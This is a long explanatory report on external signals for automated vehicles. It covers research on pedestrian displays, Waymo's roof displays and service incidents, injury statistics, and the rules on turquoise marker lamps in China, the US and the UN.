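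Colley and colleagues found that the light's benefits persisted despite distraction. Participants still rated it favourably when other people stood nearby or crossed their path. However, the bystanders never had to work out which of them the light was for, and the participant faced only one yielding car at a time, so the experiment did not test whether one light can serve a crowd.

### Why displays do better in virtual reality

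Tran and colleagues note that displays tend to produce clear benefits in virtual reality but mixed results on physical vehicles. The field studies fit this pattern, since most pedestrians crossed much the same way with or without a display. Several features of the simulator experiments favour displays.

Participants generally know what the researchers are testing. Colley and colleagues told participants before each trial with a light strip that it would blink as soon as the car intended to let them cross, and before each trial without one that the car would not communicate through an additional display. Participants then rated how useful and understandable "the system" was, and someone who has just read that a feature is missing is likely to rate it lower. The researchers also wrote that they had not explained the light's meaning because they wanted to see whether it was intuitive, but the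 text they gave participants did explain it.

The virtual street also makes the display easy to notice. In the simplest experiments, participants have nothing to do but watch for one car, which arrives on cue. Pedestrians often failed to notice a light strip that Nissan's researchers tested in busy city traffic. In another street trial that used a disguised driver, pedestrians looked at the car no more often when it had a display than when it didn't.

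The cars' behaviour adds to the effect. In the 2019 experiment, all the cars approached in the same way until they were 35 metres away, so until then a display that changed at 50 metres was the only way to tell which ones would stop. Real streets offer other clues, such as a marked crossing, a queue ahead or a car that has been slowing gently. The headset's resolution may matter as well. Some participants found the text hard to read from far away, and a slight change in a car's speed would presumably be hard to see too.

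The absence of danger affects the results less predictably. It could make people follow a false light that they would have checked on a real street, which would exaggerate over-reliance. It could also make them bolder without a display, which would hide some of the display's benefit.

### What 620 publications agree on

Tran and colleagues searched four databases in July 2025 and found 1,961 separate records. They kept 512 and added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews, for 620 publications in total. They included any peer-reviewed publication in English that discussed, even briefly, how automated vehicles communicate with people outside. They classed 57 of the 620 as peripheral. Tran coded all the publications by hand, using software only to flag possible omissions. The codes covered the road users and vehicles, the kind of signal, details such as colour and timing, the traffic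 situation, and the type of research.

Light was the most common kind of signal, with 163 publications, followed by screens and panels with 153. Designs with human features appeared in 47, sound in 44 and projection in 37. Only 14 publications dealt with malfunctions, misleading signals or over-trust, and 13 with familiarity or repeated exposure, although these topics matter most for safety.

Tran and colleagues compared 55 reviews and taxonomies and found broad agreement that pedestrians and automated cars need some form of communication, which may be the car's motion. Researchers favour simple messages about the car's state or intentions over instructions, although participants in experiments sometimes prefer to be told what to do. That preference is weak evidence against the consensus when it comes from experiments with a single pedestrian, because these can't reveal the risk that an instruction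 reaches the wrong person.

Many reviews draw on the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. One review concluded that encounters with cars are consistently safer and more efficient when the cars have displays. Tran and colleagues list this finding among the points of agreement, but they also report that researchers still dispute whether displays are needed. Both statements can be accurate if most of the underlying experiments used a signal that was always right.

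Tran and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis, which would have pooled the results into one estimate of how much displays help, because researchers use the same label for different measures, work in settings that range from headsets to public roads, and often don't report the size of the effects. Even the experiments described above measure promptness in ways too different to average meaningfully. The 2019 team recorded the share of time for which people felt safe, Kaleefathullah and colleagues timed people from the start of the trial, and Sun and colleagues timed them from their first look at the car.

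In their review, Tran and colleagues coded some categories, including the types of road user, from titles and abstracts alone, and they probably missed work published in other languages. They mainly recommend that researchers compare signals, run longer trials on roads, and work out a basic signal that all cars could share, instead of testing more individual light bars in small laboratory studies.

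### Are displays needed?

De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against displays and five in favour. The best-known objection is that pedestrians rely on a car's motion, so nothing needs to replace the missing driver. Field studies largely support this for ordinary crossings. Supporters of displays cite studies of eye contact. In one car park, pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. In an online experiment, a driver's eye contact made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing or waiting, but had no effect when it was far away. Like the field studies, this experiment supports a signal that works within a few metres of a slow or stationary car, but not a large display meant for people 50 metres away.

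Supporters also argue that a display can do more than replace the driver, because an automated car can show its plan before acting on it and so let people cross earlier than they could in front of a human driver. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance". People gained 0.8 seconds in the 2019 experiment and two seconds with Sun and colleagues' adaptive display, which supports the argument, but Colley and colleagues' pedestrians gained nothing measurable. Neither the 2019 team nor Sun and colleagues compared a display with earlier braking, so the display's added value over earlier braking is uncertain.

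The objection that displays cause distraction, confusion and over-reliance has the strongest experimental support of the three. It applies most to intent messages and instructions that appear before the car slows, which also save the most time.

Pedestrians do say they want displays. In the 2019 experiment, 23 of 28 people ranked the car without a display last. However, people also liked Nissan's strip in principle after failing to notice it, so approval doesn't reliably show whether people use a display. An airport trial is more persuasive because it lasted three and a half months. The operators fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles, and 197 staff who encountered the vehicles reported good experiences more often than bad ones.

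Another argument for displays is that they can carry other kinds of message. In a virtual-reality test, people who gestured to a car stopped gesturing sooner if it displayed "I SEE YOU" in response. Designers have proposed that a parked car could warn a pedestrian about a vehicle hidden behind it. Both uses are plausible, but there is little evidence for them so far.

The last argument for displays is that a car's motion can mislead people too. European researchers analysed 56 junction crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. Motion is therefore an imperfect signal, but a lamp that signals yielding can't help a cyclist the car hasn't detected. De Winter and Dodou themselves suggest better detection and an early signal that the car is about to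 turn as remedies.

Exaggerated motion may need standards and practice just as lights do. In an experiment with 1,104 people, a car in a video moved sideways in its lane to show that it was going to stop. The effect was small, and few people understood the movement. Many thought the car was avoiding them or had made an error.

The remaining objection is that designers can't agree on colours, wording or who should receive a message. This disagreement supports Norman's call for standards, but it doesn't show that a shared signal would fail. Turn signals and brake lights also began as optional additions to hand signals. Tran and colleagues offer a closer comparison, the sounds that help blind people at pedestrian crossings. Early critics said that ordinary visual signals were enough for most people and that badly designed sounds could encourage over-reliance. Even the major American organisations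 of blind people disagreed about the sounds. The debate gradually shifted to which crossings needed them, for whom, and in what form.

Tran and colleagues want researchers to ask the same questions about displays on cars. Existing research is poorly suited to answering them because it has concentrated on sighted adults. Only 30 of the publications focused on age, and only 11 on disability or other differences in ability.

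## Robotaxis in service: their signals and how people deal with them

Google once patented far more elaborate signals than its robotaxis now use. Its patent *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), filed in 2013, describes a car that detects someone about to cross, works out whether to stop, slow down or yield, and then notifies the person with a sign, lights, a loudspeaker or a "physical signaling device". Epstein reported in Quartz that a second patent, which Google obtained in November 2015, covered mechanical hands, signals that it was safe to cross, and robotic eyes to show pedestrians that the car had seen them.

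Google's project became Waymo, now the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. Its cars still had no special signals to show what they intended to do, according to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018). Waymo was instead preparing its software for unpredictable pedestrians. Meanwhile, Ford tried a blinking screen above the windscreen, and the start-up Drive.ai ran robotaxis in Dallas with text on their sides. Waymo added roof displays in 2020, but their first purpose was to help riders find the right car. It added a signal for pedestrians in 2023, ten years after the first patent application.

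### Waymo's roof display and loudspeakers

The table combines accounts of Waymo's signals from Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California regulator that licenses its passenger service, and The Verge's *How will driverless cars 'talk' to pedestrians?* (2023).

| Signal | Where it appears | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters in a colour chosen by the rider | Roof, when the car arrives | State: this is your car |
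| Boarding icon | Back of the roof display | State: stopped for a rider |
| Exiting icon | All four sides of the roof display | State: someone is getting out |
| Shifting grey and white rectangles | Front of the roof display | Intent: yielding to a pedestrian |
| Yellow pedestrian symbol | Back of the roof display | State: a pedestrian is crossing |
| Spoken messages | Outside loudspeakers | State, intent or instruction |

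Orlee Smith, a product manager at Waymo, told The Verge that the hardest part was making the symbols inform people without seeming to give them orders. She wanted a pedestrian to understand that the car "is yielding, it's not going to drive right now". That message is most useful close to a car that has almost stopped, where field studies found that the car's motion no longer provides cues. Smith also expected people to need time to learn the signal. Moving rectangles don't resemble anything else in traffic, so a visitor seeing them for the first time has to guess what they mean.

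The symbol on the back has a stronger justification. A driver who comes up behind a stopped taxi may assume that it is dropping someone off, pull out to pass, and hit a pedestrian hidden in front of it. The taxi's motion can't prevent this mistake, because a car stopped for a pedestrian looks the same from behind as one stopped for a passenger. The yellow figure shows why the taxi has stopped. It also reduces the danger that a yielding signal at the front will draw someone into the path of a second car, as long as the second driver sees the figure and understands it.

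Waymo is less reluctant to give instructions by voice. Its staff can look through the car's cameras and choose a recording to play. One is a request to back up that begins "I'm planning to move but need more space", and another is an order to stop because the authorities are on their way. The car can also play some messages without help. An instruction is easier to defend by voice than on a roof display because a staff member can see who is standing there, although everyone else within earshot hears it too.

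Sound also reaches people who have nothing to do with the car. A reversing beep is useful to a person behind the car, but it becomes a nuisance when dozens of cars reverse near bedrooms. Tran and colleagues report that Waymo added legally required reversing beeps in 2025. That summer, residents near a Waymo charging depot in Santa Monica complained that cars beeped through the night.

### Zoox, Tesla, Baidu and Pony.ai

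Other operators have put fewer signals on the road. Tran and colleagues describe Zoox, which Amazon owns, as relying on coloured lights and ordinary turn signals. Zoox has also worked on aiming sound at particular people. Its vehicle has no steering wheel and can travel in either direction, so its body doesn't show which end is the front, as the shape of most cars does. Until the vehicle moves, the main signifier for pedestrians is its lights, which are white at the front and red at the back and swap when it changes direction.

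Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with Model Y cars that had the word "Robotaxi" on the side but no roof display. An employee sat in the front passenger seat, and a pedestrian who saw them could easily mistake the car for an ordinary one. Tesla later began to run some cars without an employee.

In China, Baidu and Pony.ai depend mainly on motion cues. Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented external interface in wide use at either company. This doesn't prove that none exists, because the search relied on public sources and the one for Pony.ai dates from 2019. WeRide, another Chinese operator, has used an ordinary horn, in line with local driving habits. People understand a horn easily in a city where drivers honk all the time, but it could seem aggressive in a quieter city.

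### What passengers see and hear

Waymo's cabin screen lets a passenger start the trip, lock the doors, call for help or ask the car to pull over. If she presses "Pull over", the screen and a voice confirm the request and tell her that the car is looking for a safe place. This is good feedback in Norman's sense, because without it she might think a half-minute delay meant the button hadn't worked. She can also cancel the request or, at the drop-off point, ask the car to pull ahead to the next suitable spot.

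Waymo's passenger screen provides some of the information that people in a taxi get from the driver. Google Design, in an article on the display, points out that a taxi passenger can ask about the route or notice that the driver is watching someone in a crosswalk. Waymo's designers limited what the screen shows so that it would communicate more, and they marked the car's route with a glowing green path. The experiments on windscreen displays also supported showing the car's own planned path.

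Passengers who can't see the screen can turn on extra audio that explains, for example, why the car is yielding. They can also make a waiting car chime or honk so they can find it. Waymo limits how often they can honk, to spare bystanders the noise.

In July 2026 Waymo added Google's Gemini voice assistant to the Ojai, its new purpose-built robotaxi. Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo's Newest Robotaxi* reports that the assistant can adjust the temperature, talk about landmarks and help with language practice, and that it stays inactive until a rider uses it. Waymo also changed the three screens so that a passenger in the right rear seat gets full controls on the nearest one and a simplified trip view on the others. These changes mostly improve comfort, though a fluent assistant may also lead passengers to overestimate how well the car drives.

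### Cars that stop and puzzle everyone else

The best-known observational research on how these cars interact with other road users is *The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, who had earlier worked on Nissan's light strip. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), the researchers examined 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos and studied individual sequences in depth. The videos showed Waymo's cars and Teslas running "Full Self-Driving" software, which a human driver has to supervise. The researchers concentrated on yielding and found that the cars sometimes failed to yield and sometimes failed to go when others yielded to them.

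In one sequence, a family stands beside a road with no crosswalk. The car slows as it approaches, and the adults wave it on, but it stops beside them and waits. When the family starts to cross, the car moves forward and they jump back.

For the family, the stop was a signifier that they should go first, because a human driver who stops after being waved on is declining the offer. The software had apparently stopped the car only because people were near the road, so the family misread the stop. They also got no feedback on their wave. A yielding light would probably have made the encounter worse, because it would have confirmed their misreading just before the car moved off. The car should have either driven on when they waved or stayed where it was.

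In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) argues that road users combine elements of movement to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences. His article, first published in The Conversation, criticises self-driving cars for stopping in the middle of the road whenever they detect an apparent problem, sometimes with emergency vehicles nearby. A stop that seems safe to an engineer considering one car at a time leaves the driver behind with an unexplained obstacle.

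The videos are good evidence that these failures happen, and they show second by second how a misunderstanding develops. They can't be used to estimate how often the failures happen, because people are more likely to upload a strange encounter than a dull one. The software has also changed a good deal since 2023. Brown was still making the argument in 2026, but that is an expert's judgement, not a measurement of how the newer cars behave. An observer at the kerb could measure the failure rate by counting every encounter, as Lee and colleagues did with human drivers.

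### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation blacked out much of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

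Waymo says in its filing that its remote staff usually give the software information and suggestions, within seconds, and that the car does the driving. This works if few cars need help at the same time, but a fleet can jam even if 95% of its decisions need no help. As an invented example, suppose 500 cars are on the road, and each reaches a dark junction once a minute and asks for help at one in 20 of them. That makes 25 requests a minute. If each takes 30 seconds to answer, eight staff can answer only 16 a minute. The queue grows until about 180 cars are stuck and the 320 still moving make only 16 requests a minute. Each stuck car then waits about 11 minutes.

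People near a stopped robotaxi got no message about what it was doing. At a four-way stop, a stationary car normally means that its driver is waiting for a turn, so other drivers hold back and expect it to go. A robotaxi waiting for an answer from remote staff looks the same. Hazard lights show that something is wrong, but not whether the car will move in two seconds or 20 minutes, which other drivers need to know before going around it.

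Waymo already has a suitable recorded message, which says that the car can't move and help is on the way. A driver two cars back with the windows closed won't hear it. If staff have to select the message, they may also be busy with the backlog that caused the problem. A roof symbol meaning "stuck, go around" would reach more people, and the software could switch it on automatically after a fixed delay. But the symbol would not have cleared the junctions, and the main remedy is for cars to request help less often.

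### Police officers and firefighters

A police officer or firefighter can shout at a human driver, who will usually move, but has no equally obvious way to reach whoever is responsible for a driverless car. In January 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, which has since closed its service, drove into a fire scene in San Francisco. City officials told regulators that firefighters tried to keep it from running over their hoses, but it stopped only when they smashed a front window.

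Those firefighters faced a wide gulf of execution because they had a simple goal but no visible control that would achieve it. They also had no feedback, since nothing on the car showed whether it had detected them or determined that it should stay back. Breaking the glass stopped the car, but nobody would have guessed beforehand that it would.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The car responded correctly to their lights by pulling over, but there was no driver to talk to or ticket, so the officers had to contact the company.

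Responders can now reach a Waymo hotline through a QR code on the car's window, and staff can speak to them through the car's speakers. A recording can ask officers to come to the front window to talk to a representative. Staff can also authorise police to switch the car to manual mode and drive it away.

Responders need to know how to get a robotaxi moved. A firefighter in gloves has to notice and scan the code with a phone, reach someone, explain the problem and get permission before anyone can move the car. Waymo typically answers riders' calls and chats within 60 seconds, which is acceptable for a passenger with a question but a long wait when an ambulance is stuck behind the car.

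Training shortens the process, and Waymo has trained more than 35,000 responders at over 150 agencies in person. The need for this training suggests that the car doesn't make the procedure obvious. Norman would prefer a design that an untrained officer could use. A large, standard marking showing where to speak would help responders make contact, and software that obeys a raised hand would often make contact unnecessary.

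### Doors that open and doors that stay open

Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) describes two protections against "dooring", in which someone opens a car door into the path of a cyclist. The car warns the passenger by sound and on the screen if it detects an approaching cyclist or other road user. The roof display shows people outside that someone may be about to open a door.

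The warning to the passenger matters most because she controls the door. The roof icon helps cyclists only if it appears early. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers about 8 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and another 5 metres while braking at 3 m/s², so he needs to see and understand the icon about 2.4 seconds before he would reach the door. An icon that lights up when the car stops can give him that time, but one that lights up only when the passenger pulls the handle may not.

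The Ojai's sliding doors don't swing into a cyclist's path, although a passenger can still step into it. In Norman's terms, they largely remove the old door's affordance of hitting a cyclist, which Waymo has added signifiers to prevent.

Passengers cause a different problem when they walk away without closing the door properly. A taxi driver would shut it, but a driverless car has to wait for someone else to do it. In early 2026 Waymo confirmed that it was paying DoorDash couriers to close its cars' doors in Atlanta.

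A passenger who leaves a robotaxi's door open lacks feedback when she could easily fix the problem, because she has stopped looking at the cabin screen and expects the trip to be over. A phone alert or a voice from the outside speakers could still reach her a few steps away, and Waymo already uses both to tell riders that they may have left something behind. Once she is gone, the affordance remains, since any passer-by could close the door, but people are reluctant to touch a stranger's car and may not realise that the open door is keeping it there. A spoken request would supply the missing signifier, though doors that close themselves would make the request unnecessary.

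### People who take advantage of cautious cars

In *Seeing the unforeseen follies of autonomous vehicles*, Norman (2017) predicted that, for entertainment and to make trouble, people would exploit cars programmed not to hit them. He imagined people walking or driving in front of the cars regardless of traffic lights, standing in front of one to trap it, and holding mirrors up to its sensors.

People have since done much of this, and not only for fun. In 2023 activists in San Francisco who opposed robotaxis found that they could immobilise one by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. In 2024 two men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo and harassed the woman inside, who couldn't drive away. Some of the Santa Monica residents who objected to the beeping blocked cars.

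The cone worked because Waymo's cars are designed to stop, or remain stopped, if they detect that someone has interfered with their sensors. It would be reckless to leave out this safety feature, but it also lets any bystander stop the car, so the men outside had more control over it than the woman inside did.

The countermeasures in Waymo's 2026 filing let passengers use the cabin screen to sound the horn or report an urgent need for help, and let staff play warnings outside the car. General Motors has patented a more forceful sequence, which Tran and colleagues describe. Depending on the risk, the car would escalate from lights and sounds to driving around the person or notifying the authorities. A warning that the police are coming may deter a prankster, but it has less effect on an activist who wants attention.

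These incidents are conspicuous but may be rare. Ordinary pedestrians who no longer bother to wait could cause more delay. Suppose people arrive at a crossing at random, at an average rate of *λ* a second, and the car needs a clear gap of *τ* seconds. If the car always lets them go first, its average wait is

(e^(*λτ*) − *λτ* − 1) / *λ*

A car that needs a five-second gap between pedestrians waits about 17 seconds when 30 people a minute cross in front of it, and about 142 seconds when 60 do. So if 60 people a minute reach the crossing, and half of them would hold back for a human driver but none would for a robotaxi, the robotaxi waits about eight times as long as the human driver. Real pedestrians often cross in groups, which leaves longer gaps, but the wait still rises much faster than the number of people who insist on going first.

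No one knows whether pedestrians have changed this much. Disguised-driver studies offer hints, such as the German finding that people started crossing slightly sooner in front of an apparently driverless car. Waymo said in 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive. Edging forward signals to others to let the car go, just as it does when a human is driving, and the car can still stop if nobody gives way. But people may also learn that the car will always stop, and edging forward won't work on those who know this.

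### What the injury figures measure

Waymo's safety record is the strongest evidence that a car can operate safely with few signals. Waymo compares its injury crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes that injured | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
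|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The counts are small, but chance can't explain gaps this wide. If the expected numbers are right, a standard 95% interval puts the reduction at roughly 85% to 97% for pedestrians and 74% to 94% for cyclists. An earlier Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found similar reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists.

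The expected numbers are harder to establish. Waymo takes police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. That national estimate may be wrong for a particular city, but even without the adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, nine times Waymo's total. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June 2026 announcement that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions.

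An independent IIHS analysis found a smaller benefit when it counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

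These crash and mileage figures don't measure confusion or delay. They would not include the family who jumped back onto the kerb, a pedestrian who waited through three false starts, or the ten minutes a car spent blocking a junction.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. This is fair to both sides, because police data also leave out untouched human-driven cars, but it excludes the accidents that a misleading signal is most likely to cause. Waymo's injury count doesn't change if a pedestrian trusts the yielding display, walks past the Waymo and gets hit by a car in the next lane, or if a cyclist swerves around a stalled robotaxi into traffic.

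The effect of the signals can't be separated from the other differences between a Waymo and an average driver. The software doesn't drink, text or get tired, and its sensors cover all directions at once. Nearly all the miles also date from after October 2023, when Waymo began to introduce the yielding display, so the record can't show how the same cars would have done without it or whether it helped.

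Waymo could test this by switching the display off in a random half of its cars, but injuries would be too rare to be a good measure. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles. Even if switching the display off doubled that rate, a trial would need about 900 million miles in each half of the fleet to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in June 2026, that would take more than eight years. Comparing how long pedestrians hesitate, how often they step back, and how often other drivers honk could take only weeks, because these events happen every day and the cars' cameras and microphones can record them.

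## Whether an automated car should identify itself: surveys and rules

A Waymo is easy to recognise by the sensors on its roof. A private car with a Level 3 feature looks like any other car, even though the person in the driver's seat may be reading, so the dispute over labels is mainly about these cars. The usual proposal is a *marker lamp*, an exterior lamp that shows only that the car is driving itself, not whether it will stop for a pedestrian.

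### The case for a label

Police officers have the most practical use for a label. An officer who pulls alongside a driver watching a film can't tell from the car's movement whether the driver is using a Level 2 or a Level 3 feature, and therefore whether the driver is breaking the law. Mercedes-Benz makes this argument for the lamps on cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. However, a driver using a Level 3 feature has to stay awake and ready to take over, while a passenger in a Level 4 car can sleep. If both levels use the same lamp, an officer who sees someone with closed eyes still can't tell whether that person should be awake.

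If an automated car identified itself, other road users could adjust their expectations. Someone who knows that software is driving may be less inclined to rely on a wave, and a driver behind may leave more room for a cautious stop. A proposal to a UN task force, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), adds public acceptance and the smooth passage of emergency vehicles as reasons for marking the car. An ambulance driver behind a marked car would know that the person inside might not be checking the mirrors.

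Some supporters of labelling argue that people have a right to know when a car is automated. In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing red flag" law, under which people could always tell that they were dealing with an autonomous system. He named it after a British law that once required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. His argument does not depend on labels changing anyone's behaviour.

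A sticker might satisfy Walsh, and Singapore has required vehicles in its automated-driving trials to carry prominent markings. A sticker is cheap and can't fail, but it remains in place when a human takes the wheel. The police need to know whether the car or a human is driving at the moment, and showing that requires a lamp.

### The case against

Volvo planned to leave the self-driving cars in a London trial unmarked. Erik Coelingh, one of its senior engineers, told the *Observer* in 2016 that he expected some people to brake hard in front of marked cars or get in their way. Norman predicted similar pranks a year later. Leaving a car unmarked protects it only if people can't otherwise tell that it is self-driving, so this argument is much stronger for a private saloon than for a robotaxi.

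A label can also carry a stigma. Learner drivers in Britain display a red L, which warns others to expect mistakes. A company that believes its software drives better than people has little reason to want a similar label on its cars.

Critics also worry that, after a crash, a carmaker could argue that the lamp had warned the pedestrian, who should have taken more care. A blind person or a small child could not use the warning. American motoring interests made a similar argument in the 1920s, when they promoted the idea of "jaywalking" and helped shift the blame for collisions onto people on foot. A legislature could rule out the carmaker's argument by stating explicitly that the lamp doesn't reduce anyone's duty of care.

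The remaining objection is that nobody has shown that a label makes anyone safer.

### What the public and the experts prefer

The best-known survey on labelling automated cars comes from a British research project whose team included Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London. The team surveyed 4,860 members of the British public at the end of 2021, with questions based on more than 50 expert interviews and a programme of public dialogue (*Driverless Futures*). They asked respondents whether they agreed that it "must be clear to other road users" if a vehicle is driving itself. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) also reports a parallel survey of experts.

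According to published accounts, between 86% and 88% of the public agreed. The insurance company Jerry, which wrongly credits the survey to MIT, reports that 88% of the public and 44% of the experts agreed. Stilgoe wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that only 4% of the public disagreed, compared with 28% of the experts.

The gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error. Even if only 20 experts had answered, a rough 95% interval around the 44% who agreed would run from 22% to 66%. Still, more experts agreed than disagreed, and about 28% took neither side. The experts were divided but leaned towards labelling, so it would be wrong to cite them as opponents.

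Part of the gap may reflect what each group had in mind. Some people who work on automated vehicles have an interest in seeing them accepted, and many have heard about the risk of bullying. A member of the public reading the statement for the first time sees a benefit and no drawback. People also tend to agree with survey statements, whatever the topic. A better question would ask people to choose, for example, between a car with a lamp, which other drivers may exploit, and a car without one, which nobody can identify as automated.

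The answers are still good evidence about what people consider fair. If nearly nine in ten want to know when software is driving, a government that allows unmarked cars ought to explain why, and it may lose public trust if people find out only after a crash. The survey can't show whether people would notice a lamp, understand it or behave differently because of it, and most respondents had probably never encountered a driverless car. In the disguised-driver studies, many people failed to notice that the driver's seat looked empty, which is a more obvious sign than a small turquoise light.

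Preferences have nevertheless influenced the rules. In April 2025 Japan presented the UN's working party on vehicle lighting with a survey of drivers in Japan, the United States, Britain and Germany on the need for marker lamps. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025), the chair then encouraged the task force to draft a separate regulation.

### Whether a label changes behaviour

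A few experiments have tested cars marked as self-driving, with mixed results. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018) had 24 people stand beside a road and indicate when they would no longer cross in front of an approaching car. In some trials the car had "self-driving" signs and its driver seemed inattentive. The gaps people would accept did not detectably change.

Fuest and colleagues (2020) had 40 people in a driving simulator encounter automated cars on a motorway, at roadworks, in a traffic jam and during a lane change. The automated cars followed German traffic rules strictly, so they drove a little oddly. People drove in much the same way whether or not the cars were marked as automated, and they found the marked cars no less disturbing. The marking may have made little difference because people could already recognize the cars by their odd driving.

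In a Dutch field test with 18 drivers, Soni and colleagues (2022) found that drivers pulled out into smaller gaps in front of a car that appeared to be automated, and left less room when they moved back in after overtaking it. These results support Volvo's concern.

These samples are small, and most participants were encountering such a car for the first time. The results are consistent with a label having little effect at first, then encouraging people to take advantage of the car once they learn how readily it yields. Waymo, for example, could test this with a randomised trial on its roof display that counts how often other drivers cut in.

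### Turquoise, and what happened to it in China

SAE International chose turquoise, a blue-green that regulators also call cyan, for automated driving marker lamps before most countries had any rule. It published *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), known as J3134, in May 2019 and revised it in December 2025. The document is a recommended practice, so carmakers may ignore it unless a government adopts it.

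Mercedes-Benz put turquoise lamps on the road, arguing that the colour is easy to see and unlike existing lamps, traffic lights and emergency lights. This argument addresses whether people would notice the lamps but not how they would respond. In December 2023 the company obtained permits in California and Nevada. California's permit covers testing on freeways, according to Electronic Design's *How to Tell When a Mercedes-Benz Vehicle is Driving Itself*. Nevada's allows the lamps on production cars, starting with the 2026 EQS, until the law changes, as Electrek (2023) reported. The Polish news site Interia reported in *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie* that Mercedes also became the first company to get permission to test the lamps in Germany.

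The lamps spread much faster in China, but on cars with only driver assistance. Li Auto introduced them in 2022, and other makers copied them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, saw several in a Chinese shopping mall and warned in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that these cars had only Level 2 features. A turquoise lamp is useless to a police officer if it can mean either that the driver may look away or that she must not.

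Suppose a city has 1,000 Level 3 cars and 49,000 Level 2 cars, all with turquoise lamps, and all use their automation equally often. When an officer sees a lit lamp, there is a 2% chance that the driver is allowed to look away from the road. The officer would be right to ignore the lamp, even though it works correctly on every Level 3 car.

Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) reports that a ban by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology on fitting turquoise self-driving lamps to new vehicles took effect on 27 July 2026. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) explains that the lamps had never been legal because the national lighting standard, GB 4785, permits only white, yellow, amber and red. Some carmakers had put the lamps inside the turn signals, which could then glow blue.

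A state-affiliated standards institute said that the lamps caused glare at night and that other drivers were more likely to cut off or tailgate cars that had them. Zeng Qinglin, who runs the car brand Yijing, said that drivers push in because the lamp tells them the software will brake, and that the sudden braking startles the person supervising. Volvo had feared this, and it is plausible, but the institute published no figures with its claim.

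A cut-in delays the automated car only slightly. At 100 km/h, a car that keeps a two-second gap is 56 metres behind the car in front. If a 4.5-metre car moves into the middle of that gap, about 26 metres remain. The automated car has to fall back 30 metres to restore its gap, which takes about a second. The danger is that it brakes hard to do this with someone close behind, so gentler braking would remove some of the risk that the lamp creates.

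In October 2026 the ministry published a draft revision of GB 4785 that includes blue-green lamps for vehicles with Level 3 or higher automation, according to the unofficial online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The draft is consistent with the July ban, which keeps the colour off Level 2 cars so that it can have one meaning. But hundreds of thousands of older cars still have the lamps, and the ban doesn't appear to cover them. Unless the ministry makes owners or manufacturers disable the lamps, Chinese drivers will keep seeing them on cars that need supervision until those cars are off the road.

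### The American and UN drafts

In the United States, the federal lighting standard FMVSS 108 forbids any added lamp that "impairs the effectiveness of lighting equipment" that the standard requires. It is unclear whether this rules out a lamp that marks a car as automated. In October 2026 the safety regulator NHTSA proposed to resolve this by allowing, but not requiring, cyan lamps. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a car could have four to eight lamps, with one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground. They would shine steadily, and only while nobody in the car has to watch the road.

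NHTSA says that a shared signal may help people recognise how a car is operating. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren't Expected to Monitor* (2026) reports that the agency has not quantified any safety benefit and considers the evidence too thin to make the lamps compulsory. That is a reasonable reading of the experiments. But because the lamps would be optional, an officer who sees a driver reading in an unlit car still couldn't tell whether software is driving.

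The UN draft has a similar gap. The UN's vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, and its lighting experts have been working on one for marker lamps. A June 2026 version, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sets the brightness of a front lamp at 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night, which would limit the glare that people complained about in China. The lamp would come on automatically, and the driver could not switch it on by hand as an excuse to use her phone.

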